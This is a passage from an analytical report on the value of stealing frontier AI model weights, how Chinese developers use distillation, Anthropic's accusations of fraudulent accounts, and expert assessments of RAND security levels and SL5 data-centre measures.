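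The thief also gets no updates. In the current era, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average, so about three better models will appear during six months of exclusive use. The thief's other options don't improve until somebody copies these models, but his target's defenders will soon have a newer model than he does. In hacking, this can matter more than the arrival of a substitute for the stolen model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once the defenders fix a flaw and users install the update, a thief can no longer exploit it with a stolen copy.

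A thief who has only the weights also lacks the software around the model, and must build such tools or adapt free ones. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher score than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks but still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's tools for programming and office tasks. Feedback from users may become another advantage for the owner. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) singles out continuous training on users' reactions as a way for closed companies to pull ahead. A stolen copy would stop improving this way on the day of the theft, unless the thief also had millions of users.

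### Faster progress and a shorter shelf life

People who expect AGI soon expect stolen models to become more valuable, but the rapid progress they expect could also make those models obsolete sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on whose progress speeds up.

Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points in four months corresponds to about 2 points a month. Suppose first that leader and follower both move at that speed, then that both double it, and finally that only the leader doubles it and the theft happens six months later:

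| Situation | Leader's lead at the theft | Time until the follower would match the stolen model | Time until the leader gains another 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 2 points a month | 8 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both gain 4 points a month | 8 points | 2 months | 2 months |
| Leader gains 4, follower 2 | 20 points | 10 months | 2 months |

If everyone speeds up together, the period of exclusive use shrinks from four months to two. Getting the model running still takes a month, so the thief loses half the period to set-up instead of a quarter. Faster progress therefore weakens the case for stealing a model just to use it, unless the few weeks that remain are decisive in some other way.

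The last row is closer to what Aschenbrenner feared. In that case, a stolen model is out of date by the leader's standards within two months, but the thief would have needed ten months to build it. The measurements from 2026 do not yet show the gap widening like this, but they would be slow to show it. Outsiders can test only what a company releases, and after the leader jumps ahead, a backward-looking lag grows only as time passes without followers catching up.

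The short useful life of a stolen model also matters less if the thief immediately uses it for AI research, as in the earlier calculation with research multipliers. A better training method found with the model's help remains useful after the model is obsolete. But the thief needs to have enough chips, researchers and software ready before the theft, because the model may keep its value for only two months, and any preparation afterwards uses up some of that time.

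Even a temporary barrier can therefore be valuable to the defender. Security that delays the theft of a particular model by two months would remove half of a four-month period of exclusive use, or all of a two-month period. The thief can respond by waiting for the next model, so the company has to delay the theft of each new model as well.

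## Experiments and field reports on distillation and independent innovation

How soon rivals match a model depends on how much of it they can reproduce without its weights. They can train on its answers (distillation) or work out for themselves how to build an equally good model. American officials think Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, while outside analysts think it matters less. If the officials are right, China's short lag depends on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models.

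### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. A large "teacher" model gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and training adjusts a smaller "student" until its probabilities match. At each point in the text, training minimises

**loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)**

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for fragment x and q(x) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 60%, "grows" 30% and "falls" 10%. The student learns from all three numbers at once. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, and would have to ask many times to estimate the rest.

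In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert explains that outsiders can't use the original distillation technique on a closed model, because they can't see all the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. What people now call distillation is training on text that another model wrote. A thief with the weights can calculate every probability and use the original technique to distil the stolen model into a smaller one that needs fewer chips.

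To distil a model without its weights, a developer starts with a language model of its own. It sends questions to the model it wants to imitate, called the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the good ones token by token. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, because a model trained only on final results learns little about how to reach them. American companies now hide or summarise this reasoning, and Chinese developers have put much of their effort into recovering it.

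A teacher model can also grade the student model's outputs, clean up existing data and write practice problems. Lambert thinks most distillation is routine data processing of this kind.

Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's architecture, training code or unpublished methods. Facts that never come up in the teacher's answers don't transfer, and Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to carry over to the student. The results are also unpredictable. According to Lambert, researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers made their student worse.

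### What a student keeps

DeepSeek ran the best-known public distillation experiment on its own model. In early 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with smaller models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics contest for American school pupils), MATH (somewhat easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

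| Model | Weights used per fragment | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model has about a twentieth as many weights as R1, which has 671 billion in total but uses only some of them at a time. It still scores within ten points of R1 on every test.

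How much of R1's performance a student model keeps depends on the subject. The 7B model retains 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the smallest model's score is much closer to that than to R1's.

DeepSeek could train these students on R1's full reasoning, an advantage that a rival of OpenAI or Anthropic would lack. The results also cover only small models. A Chinese company trying to match the frontier would use a much larger student, which could retain more of the teacher's ability.

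### How much compute distillation saves

On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models needed several times less compute for their initial training than undistilled models with the same score. On MATH, they needed at least 100 times less. Epoch AI distrusts these figures because they differ so much between the two tests, so it also considered models with a wider range of results.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the larger models they are distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

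Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It used tenfold as the benchmark because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation reduces the compute needed threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can do roughly what would otherwise take three tenths.

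That would be a large benefit, because algorithms take about a year to become three times as efficient at the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. But leading developers distil too. Lambert recalls when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had trained Sonnet on the outputs of unreleased versions of Opus.

Distillation can save much more for someone who wants only one narrow ability. A spy agency that needs a model just for hacking, for example, could save more than the several-fold estimate.

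### Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts

Companies now get much of a model's reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Lambert argues that a company trying to catch up has to do this training itself, because the attempts must come from the model being trained. Generating them takes most of the compute, so the company can't avoid using that compute by distilling a stronger model.

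A method that DeepSeek developed, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward r. Training then uses

**advantage = (r − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all four are wrong, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

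Distillation helps a model get past this point. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then has only a 0.16% chance of containing a correct one. If training on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 56%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

A developer can manage without this help. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it prepared reasoning examples. The model learned to reason, though less efficiently. Developers can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. China has many such experts, but they cost more and work more slowly than a model.

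Followers also need varied problems and reliable ways to check the answers, and a teacher model can supply some of these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude models to help build simulated environments for training its own models, and Z.ai used them to write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, followers can get a lot of help preparing for reinforcement learning, though they still have to run it themselves.

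### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A letter of 10 June, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes, accused Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts. The September disclosure added more companies. Anthropic counts exchanges, each a request and its reply, and most of its figures are minimums:

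| Company accused | February disclosure | June letter | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

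The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges for the February and June accusations only. That is less than a third of Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba alone. SCSP labels all these counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

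Anthropic says it identified the companies by their internet addresses, account data and infrastructure, and in some cases because other firms had seen the same users. It also says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such details make the accusations more credible, but outsiders cannot check the logs. Anthropic also had an interest in the matter, since it was calling for tighter controls on chip exports and preparing to sell shares. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that the accusations could help its case with investors or raise doubts about its future profits.

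Exchange counts are a poor measure of what the companies learned. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their models' work, and saved at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, which added nothing to its training data but may have sped up its work as much as the data did.

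In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, Olmo 3's dataset for one of those stages had 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

On the same assumption, though, DeepSeek's share was as much as 3.75 billion tokens, and according to Epoch AI, around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. A flagship model would need more, so Lambert may still have been right about February. DeepSeek's July traffic was about 80 times as large and was sent in only two weeks. It came too late to help train DeepSeek V4, which CAISI had already tested in May, but it could help DeepSeek's next models.

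### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic and called distillation the core of the six accused companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but not of how much worse their models would have been without it.

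In one of their lists, the agencies also name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 cannot explain the success of the original R1, which came out in early 2025.

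In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on abilities extracted from American models. The committees had received classified briefings, but they also drew on the agencies' advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent support for the advisory.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that one model was distilled from another. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several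 AI experts also objected to the lack of evidence.

Xian's reply is good evidence that Moonshot did not build the whole model from Fable's answers. But Moonshot could have used Fable in the last stages of training, which need far less data and time. The window may also have been longer than he said, since Cloutier and colleagues' dates imply that Anthropic first released Fable 5 around 9 June. The agencies repeated the Fable accusation in September. Two days later, Anthropic published a disclosure that described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and mentioned only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class.

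China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry says that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones that have trained on Chinese models, and threatens to retaliate if the United States acts against Chinese companies. In these remarks, the ministry defends distillation in general but does not address the alleged fake accounts.

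Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters or the Global Times about the June accusation. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder behind it. (In September Anthropic accused SenseTime too, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.)

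Critics also dispute the word "theft", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Kevin Wolf, who used to run US export controls, told Osmonbekov that sending questions to a model is not exporting it. Anthropic alleges the use of stolen payment cards and login details, which would be a crime whatever the legal status of the output.

The analysts' estimates are well below the officials'. Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to what Chinese companies achieve in the later stages of training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months. He wrote that in February, before the much larger figures came out. Anthropic replies that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected were enough for a significant improvement, but it doesn't say how large the improvement was.

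SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that a shrinking gap does not prove that distillation is the cause. The gap widened from about 3 points to 9 on Epoch AI's index between January and November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. It might have widened more without them, so this is only weak evidence against the officials' claims. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is the best available. By that estimate, distillation is an important help to a company short of chips, but the estimate does not support the claim that Chinese developers would have little without it.

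### Catching up by independent work

When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, it had published limited information about how the system worked, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute that o1 needed, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

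Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one runner had shown it was possible, others put in the effort and did it too.

AlphaFold 2 is the clearer example of independent work, but it was far smaller and cheaper than a frontier language model. R1 is more relevant to the question of theft, but its independence is disputed because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. The experimental version of R1 shows that DeepSeek knew how to produce reasoning without examples from o1, though DeepSeek may still have used some in the model it released.

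DeepSeek has also invented its own methods. GRPO saves compute by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same question in place of a second model that estimates how well each answer should do. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the same chips can serve more users or handle longer documents. A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to look for savings like these. But DeepSeek published both methods, so its American competitors can use them too.

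Epoch AI doubts that companies can out-invent rivals with ten times as much compute. Testing ideas takes chips, and OpenAI and Google developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models. The leading American companies also pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so evidently they still have to do most of the work of testing methods, even when they copy others' ideas. A company might need three months to train a model with a rival's new method, even if it understood the method on the day it was released.

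### Theft, distillation and independent work compared

| | Theft of weights | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usable within weeks of the theft, but the theft may take years to prepare | Can begin on the day of release, though training takes weeks or months | Months after a rival shows that something is possible, and possibly much longer otherwise |
| Cost | The spying operation, and chips to run the model | Access fees, plus the follower's own base model and reinforcement learning | The full cost of experiments and training |
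| Completeness | The whole model, without later updates or the software around it | Strong in the skills it targets, usually weaker in knowledge | Depends on the developer, who also learns how to build the next model |
| Detectability | The owner may never notice | The owner sees the traffic but may take months to identify who is behind it | The owner has nothing to detect |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes | Only indirectly | No, though others may make the same discovery |

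Stolen weights also run on the thief's own chips, while someone who buys access or obtains it by fraud uses the model owner's. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, and thinks getting around a ban on access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. For a company short of chips, a few thousand false accounts may be more useful than the weights of a model that is already on sale.

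### Released and internal models

A state whose companies can build good models has strong alternatives to stealing a released one. Those companies can query the released model, train their own models to reproduce its most useful skills, and pay to use it in their research. Stealing the weights would still give the state a complete copy that the owner can't switch off or monitor, which an intelligence agency might want for secret work.

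These substitutes are much weaker for an internal model, because outsiders can't query it and may not know what it can do. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Epoch AI expects distillation to become less useful if companies keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers.

Withholding a model does not protect it completely. Companies use internal models to write training data for the ones they sell, so a distiller can gain some of an internal model's ability by training on the public model's answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks within about five months. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai had trained it on answers from another American company's best public model and had never tried to query Mythos. But Anthropic had announced what Mythos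 could do, so Z.ai knew what was possible. Rivals would not have that information if a company kept a model entirely secret.

People who expect gradual diffusion can therefore argue that stealing a released model would change little between the United States and China, even if distillation is the core of Chinese development. But Chinese models catching up does not prove that the theft of an internal model would matter just as little. Those who expect AGI soon have a good case for guarding models that companies use to speed up their own research before release, and a much weaker one for guarding released models.

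If the officials are right, American companies should better protect their weights before they manage to block distillation, because blocking it would make theft more attractive. Blocking it would have less effect if Lambert is right.

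## Expert assessments of protecting weights from states

Internal models are the most important to protect, and they are hardest to protect from states. No company can yet buy all the defences it would need against a determined state. The main expert studies estimate that building these defences will take years, so they may not be ready in time if AGI arrives in two or three.

### How RAND drew up its scale

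RAND based its 2024 study mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government specialists, leading figures from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two experts on insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 routes an attacker might take to the weights, in nine groups. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a route if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it was a likely future danger.

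With the experts' help, RAND then scored each route's feasibility for its five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5. Each score reflects the chance that a single operation could use the route to get closer to the weights at an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that defence blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for every class of attacker up to crime syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

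The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave a range or a remark instead of a number. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, so the evidence is weakest for the levels that matter most here. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges states by public cases will therefore underestimate them, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

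### What levels 3, 4 and 5 demand

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it. These are some of the main additions:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Storage of weights | Dedicated, centrally managed devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers |
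| Access | Few people, through software that makes copying difficult | Only through specialised hardware | Supervision for everyone |
| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and key staff |
| Suppliers | As secure as the company itself | Audited hardware, strict lists of permitted software | Hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

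The number of layers matters a great deal if they fail independently. If each had an even chance of stopping an attacker, one attack in four would get through two layers, one in 16 through four, and one in 256 through eight. But a trusted employee may be able to get past several layers at once, and insiders were one of the few dangers the experts broadly agreed on.

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It left out measures that depend on new research, so it saw the remaining work mainly as development. The most optimistic of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while the most pessimistic thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered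 unnecessary or unworkable.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is working on it. In 2024 the technology was not ready for use with frontier models. Two years later, the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Their top priority was for governments to work out how to deter other states from theft and sabotage. Three of the paper's 12 writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a smaller concern for the two hardware tasks, since Irregular does not sell chips.

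### Measures that have to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with about 100 engineers and security specialists, wrote the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

The draft covers only measures that a company can't add in a hurry, such as shielding against stray radio signals, which is hard to add to a finished data centre. The task force adapted its building requirements from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They include windowless shielded enclosures, double doors that admit one person at a time, and a rule that at least two authorised people must always be present.

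Companies would also have to plan their networks before choosing sites. The weights would be in "enclaves" inside a larger network with no outside connection, and each enclave would have to fit in a single building. A physical limit would restrict how much data could leave, and staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices. This might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, so a company that adopts the rule late may already have built unsuitable ones.

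Developing suitable chips takes even longer. The draft requires AI chips that keep a model secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them, which current products don't fully do. Such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while chipmakers are still designing the product. The other measures with long lead times are inspecting suppliers and components, and vetting staff under a five-tier system.

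The task force does not know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. It also requires companies to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but calls reliable screening an unsolved research problem. Unfavourable answers to these questions could delay SL5 well beyond 2029.

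Several of these defences protect against sabotage as well as theft. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, the task force's co-leader, Lisa Thiergart (2025), argued that this makes security important even if China has caught up. She said that once AI does most AI research, a company that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never recover its position. This answers the argument that a stolen model would give a rival little it doesn't already have, but it also depends on short timelines, because a few lost weeks matter much less if progress is slow.

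### Where the leading companies stand

In the same May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on SL4, but that some companies were far behind. She based this on her own contact with the industry and said nobody had stated it publicly. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, put frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. The December press reports similarly placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Companies may have improved by about a level since early 2025, but different people made these estimates and none of them published a full assessment.

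Anthropic discloses more than most. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document, explains that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and says that no other frontier developer can either. The company lists ten security controls but has redacted the caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. It has good reason to hide its weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work. Other developers have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

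Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because better AI will help attackers. It also expects thieves to become more interested in the weights as it blocks distillation and checks customers more carefully. This supports the previous chapter's argument for securing weights before blocking distillation.

### The conflict between urgency and lead time

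People who expect AGI soon have the strongest reason to want SL5, but they also expect to have the least time to build it. SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's study, wrote that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects securing hardware supply chains and facilities to take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI automates AI research.

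Someone who expects AGI in two or three years expects it between December 2028 and December 2029. A five-year programme that began today would finish in December 2031, two or three years too late. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 would be roughly on time, with little room for delays. In May 2025 Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years and was already about three years late. MATS, a research training programme, says her team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres with frontier companies, with a goal of 2028.

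Nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, so a slow programme still has some chance of finishing in time. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in any given year stays constant. The table shows the probability that security is ready first, for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within two years and for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within ten:

| Time needed to build the security | Ready in time if AGI has a 50% chance within 2 years | Ready in time if AGI has a 50% chance within 10 years |
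|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 93% |
| 3 years | 35% | 81% |
| 5 years | 18% | 71% |

Cutting the programme from five years to three doubles the chance of success for the person with the short timeline, but raises it only from 71% to 81% for the person with the longer one. People who expect AGI soon should therefore care most about measures that are quick or that speed up slow ones. A programme that finishes late still has some value, because the models that follow the first AGI will also need protection.

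Anthropic's published safety roadmap shows the conflict inside one company. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier plans, shows that it moved the deadline for the first phase of its extreme-security project from mid-May to the end of September so that it could make more ordinary improvements first. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, but it had not focused on the matching physical protections. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

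Anthropic's deadline for most of its ordinary improvements is July 2027, but it thinks AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, even the ordinary improvements could come months too late.

The task force proposes that companies construct suitable buildings and order suitable chips now, but impose the strictest rules only if a model turns out to need them. Someone who doubts that AGI is close might still accept this as insurance, depending on the price. Companies could also protect fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that they start with internal models that are riskier than their best public one, and give these at least SL4. Testing the rules on a few models would show how much they disrupt people's work before a company applies them more widely.

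The time needed to secure weights matters for arms control too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few data centres, so that another country could monitor everything the model does. That country would need to be sure that no copies could leave those data centres. The paper also predicts that security against the strongest states will take many years, but it relies on RAND for this, so its estimate isn't independent.

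### The pessimists' case

In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage sympathetically describes people he disagrees with, who think that nobody can protect AI from sophisticated states or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. An attacker needs only one of many ways in, and states have succeeded against targets as well guarded as Iran's uranium enrichment plant. AI companies also depend on software and equipment from a huge number of suppliers and constantly change their systems.

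Competition makes the burden of security a serious problem. When Brundage wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. If strict rules halved a company's speed or annoyed its researchers into leaving, it would lose its position even if nothing was stolen. Thiergart, who wants SL5, agrees that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that the usual government practice of dividing staff into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much. Many researchers are also foreign. By one measure in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of top AI researchers come from China.

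Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that critics exaggerate how many people SL5 would affect. Most staff don't need to read the full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest conditions. That makes SL5 more practical for most of the company, but those groups may include some of the researchers competitors most want to hire.

Strict security would also slow AI safety research. Much of this work involves retraining the most capable model available, or studying its internal calculations to see why it behaves as it does. Under the *SL5 Standard*, such work has to happen inside an enclave, where nobody may program interactively and all code must be tested and approved before it runs. A researcher who now tries five ideas in an afternoon might have to wait for approval of each one. Safety researchers who need only a model's answers would be slowed much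 less. Anthropic built its prototype partly to measure how much productivity is lost, but its October update gives no figure.

The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft. In the earlier example, the leader had 12 months for testing if nobody stole its model, but only four if a rival did. Suppose theft is certain without strict security, and strict security halves the pace of safety research. Researchers would then get the equivalent of six months' full-speed work if the security prevents the theft and two if it fails, compared with four without it. Ignoring any effect on the company's other work, strict security therefore helps safety research only if it has a better than even chance of stopping the thief. Someone who thinks SL5 is hopeless should prefer faster safety research.

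### Brundage's reply

Brundage accepts most of these difficulties but thinks weights are an unusually good thing to protect. Like RAND, he thinks the file's large size helps the defender. Almost nobody needs the file itself, because customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. With the right hardware and software, a company could let people use the model freely while making its weights very hard to steal. He thinks most algorithmic secrets would take too much effort to protect, since a person can pass one on in a sentence or two.

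His examples of success are nuclear weapons and the secret keys behind internet encryption. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists while keeping them ready for use. Some encryption keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people worldwide rely on them every day.

Nevo's remarks to AI Frontiers weaken the comparison with cryptographic keys. After decades of testing, cryptographers know that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure an attacker could not extract its weights. Brundage's argument is therefore stronger for an internal model on an isolated network than for one that serves millions of customers. People with short timelines worry most about internal models. However,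 Thiergart calls it an open question whether a company could run a model at SL5 at all.

The size of the weight file may also offer less protection than Brundage and RAND assumed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression could cut the time needed to steal the weights from months to days. That would weaken the limits on outgoing data that OpenBrain relies on in *AI 2027*.

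Brown and colleagues also tested defences and found that watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that identify a stolen copy, were cheap and effective. A watermark can help prove where a model came from if it turns up in public or investigators get hold of it, but would do little against an intelligence agency that keeps the model secret.

Brundage's goal is also more modest than perfect security. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one. A state with enough chips and researchers might then build its own, but one that can't get the chips would still have a reason to steal. He also thinks security will become cheaper if companies share their tools and governments support the research, which a later chapter covers.

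### What partial security buys

A company can make theft much harder without reaching SL5. At SL3, it remains vulnerable to routine operations by the leading cyber powers. At SL4, a state would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up some other important target.

Fewer states could attempt the theft, which matters to people who worry about misuse. A major power that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. Each additional government with a copy is another place the model could leak from.

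Thiergart is confident that companies can make attacks much more expensive, though she doubts they can contain superintelligence indefinitely. She said the levels up to SL4, unlike SL5, don't require coordination between the whole industry and the government. A company that expects AGI within two years could therefore start bringing a few internal models up to SL4 now, without waiting to learn whether SL5 is possible.

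## Expert assessments of protecting algorithmic secrets

Even if a company secures an internal model, the methods that produced it can still leak. Aschenbrenner thought protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights, while Brundage thought most methods would take too much effort to protect. They disagree partly about how valuable a method is and partly about how long it can stay secret.

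### What a method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods strategically more valuable, in some respects, than any single model, because a stolen method, unlike stolen weights, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, if a rival spends $300 million a year on training a new model, and a stolen method gets the same result with a third less compute, the rival saves $100 million on the first model and $300 million over three years, enough to train an extra one.

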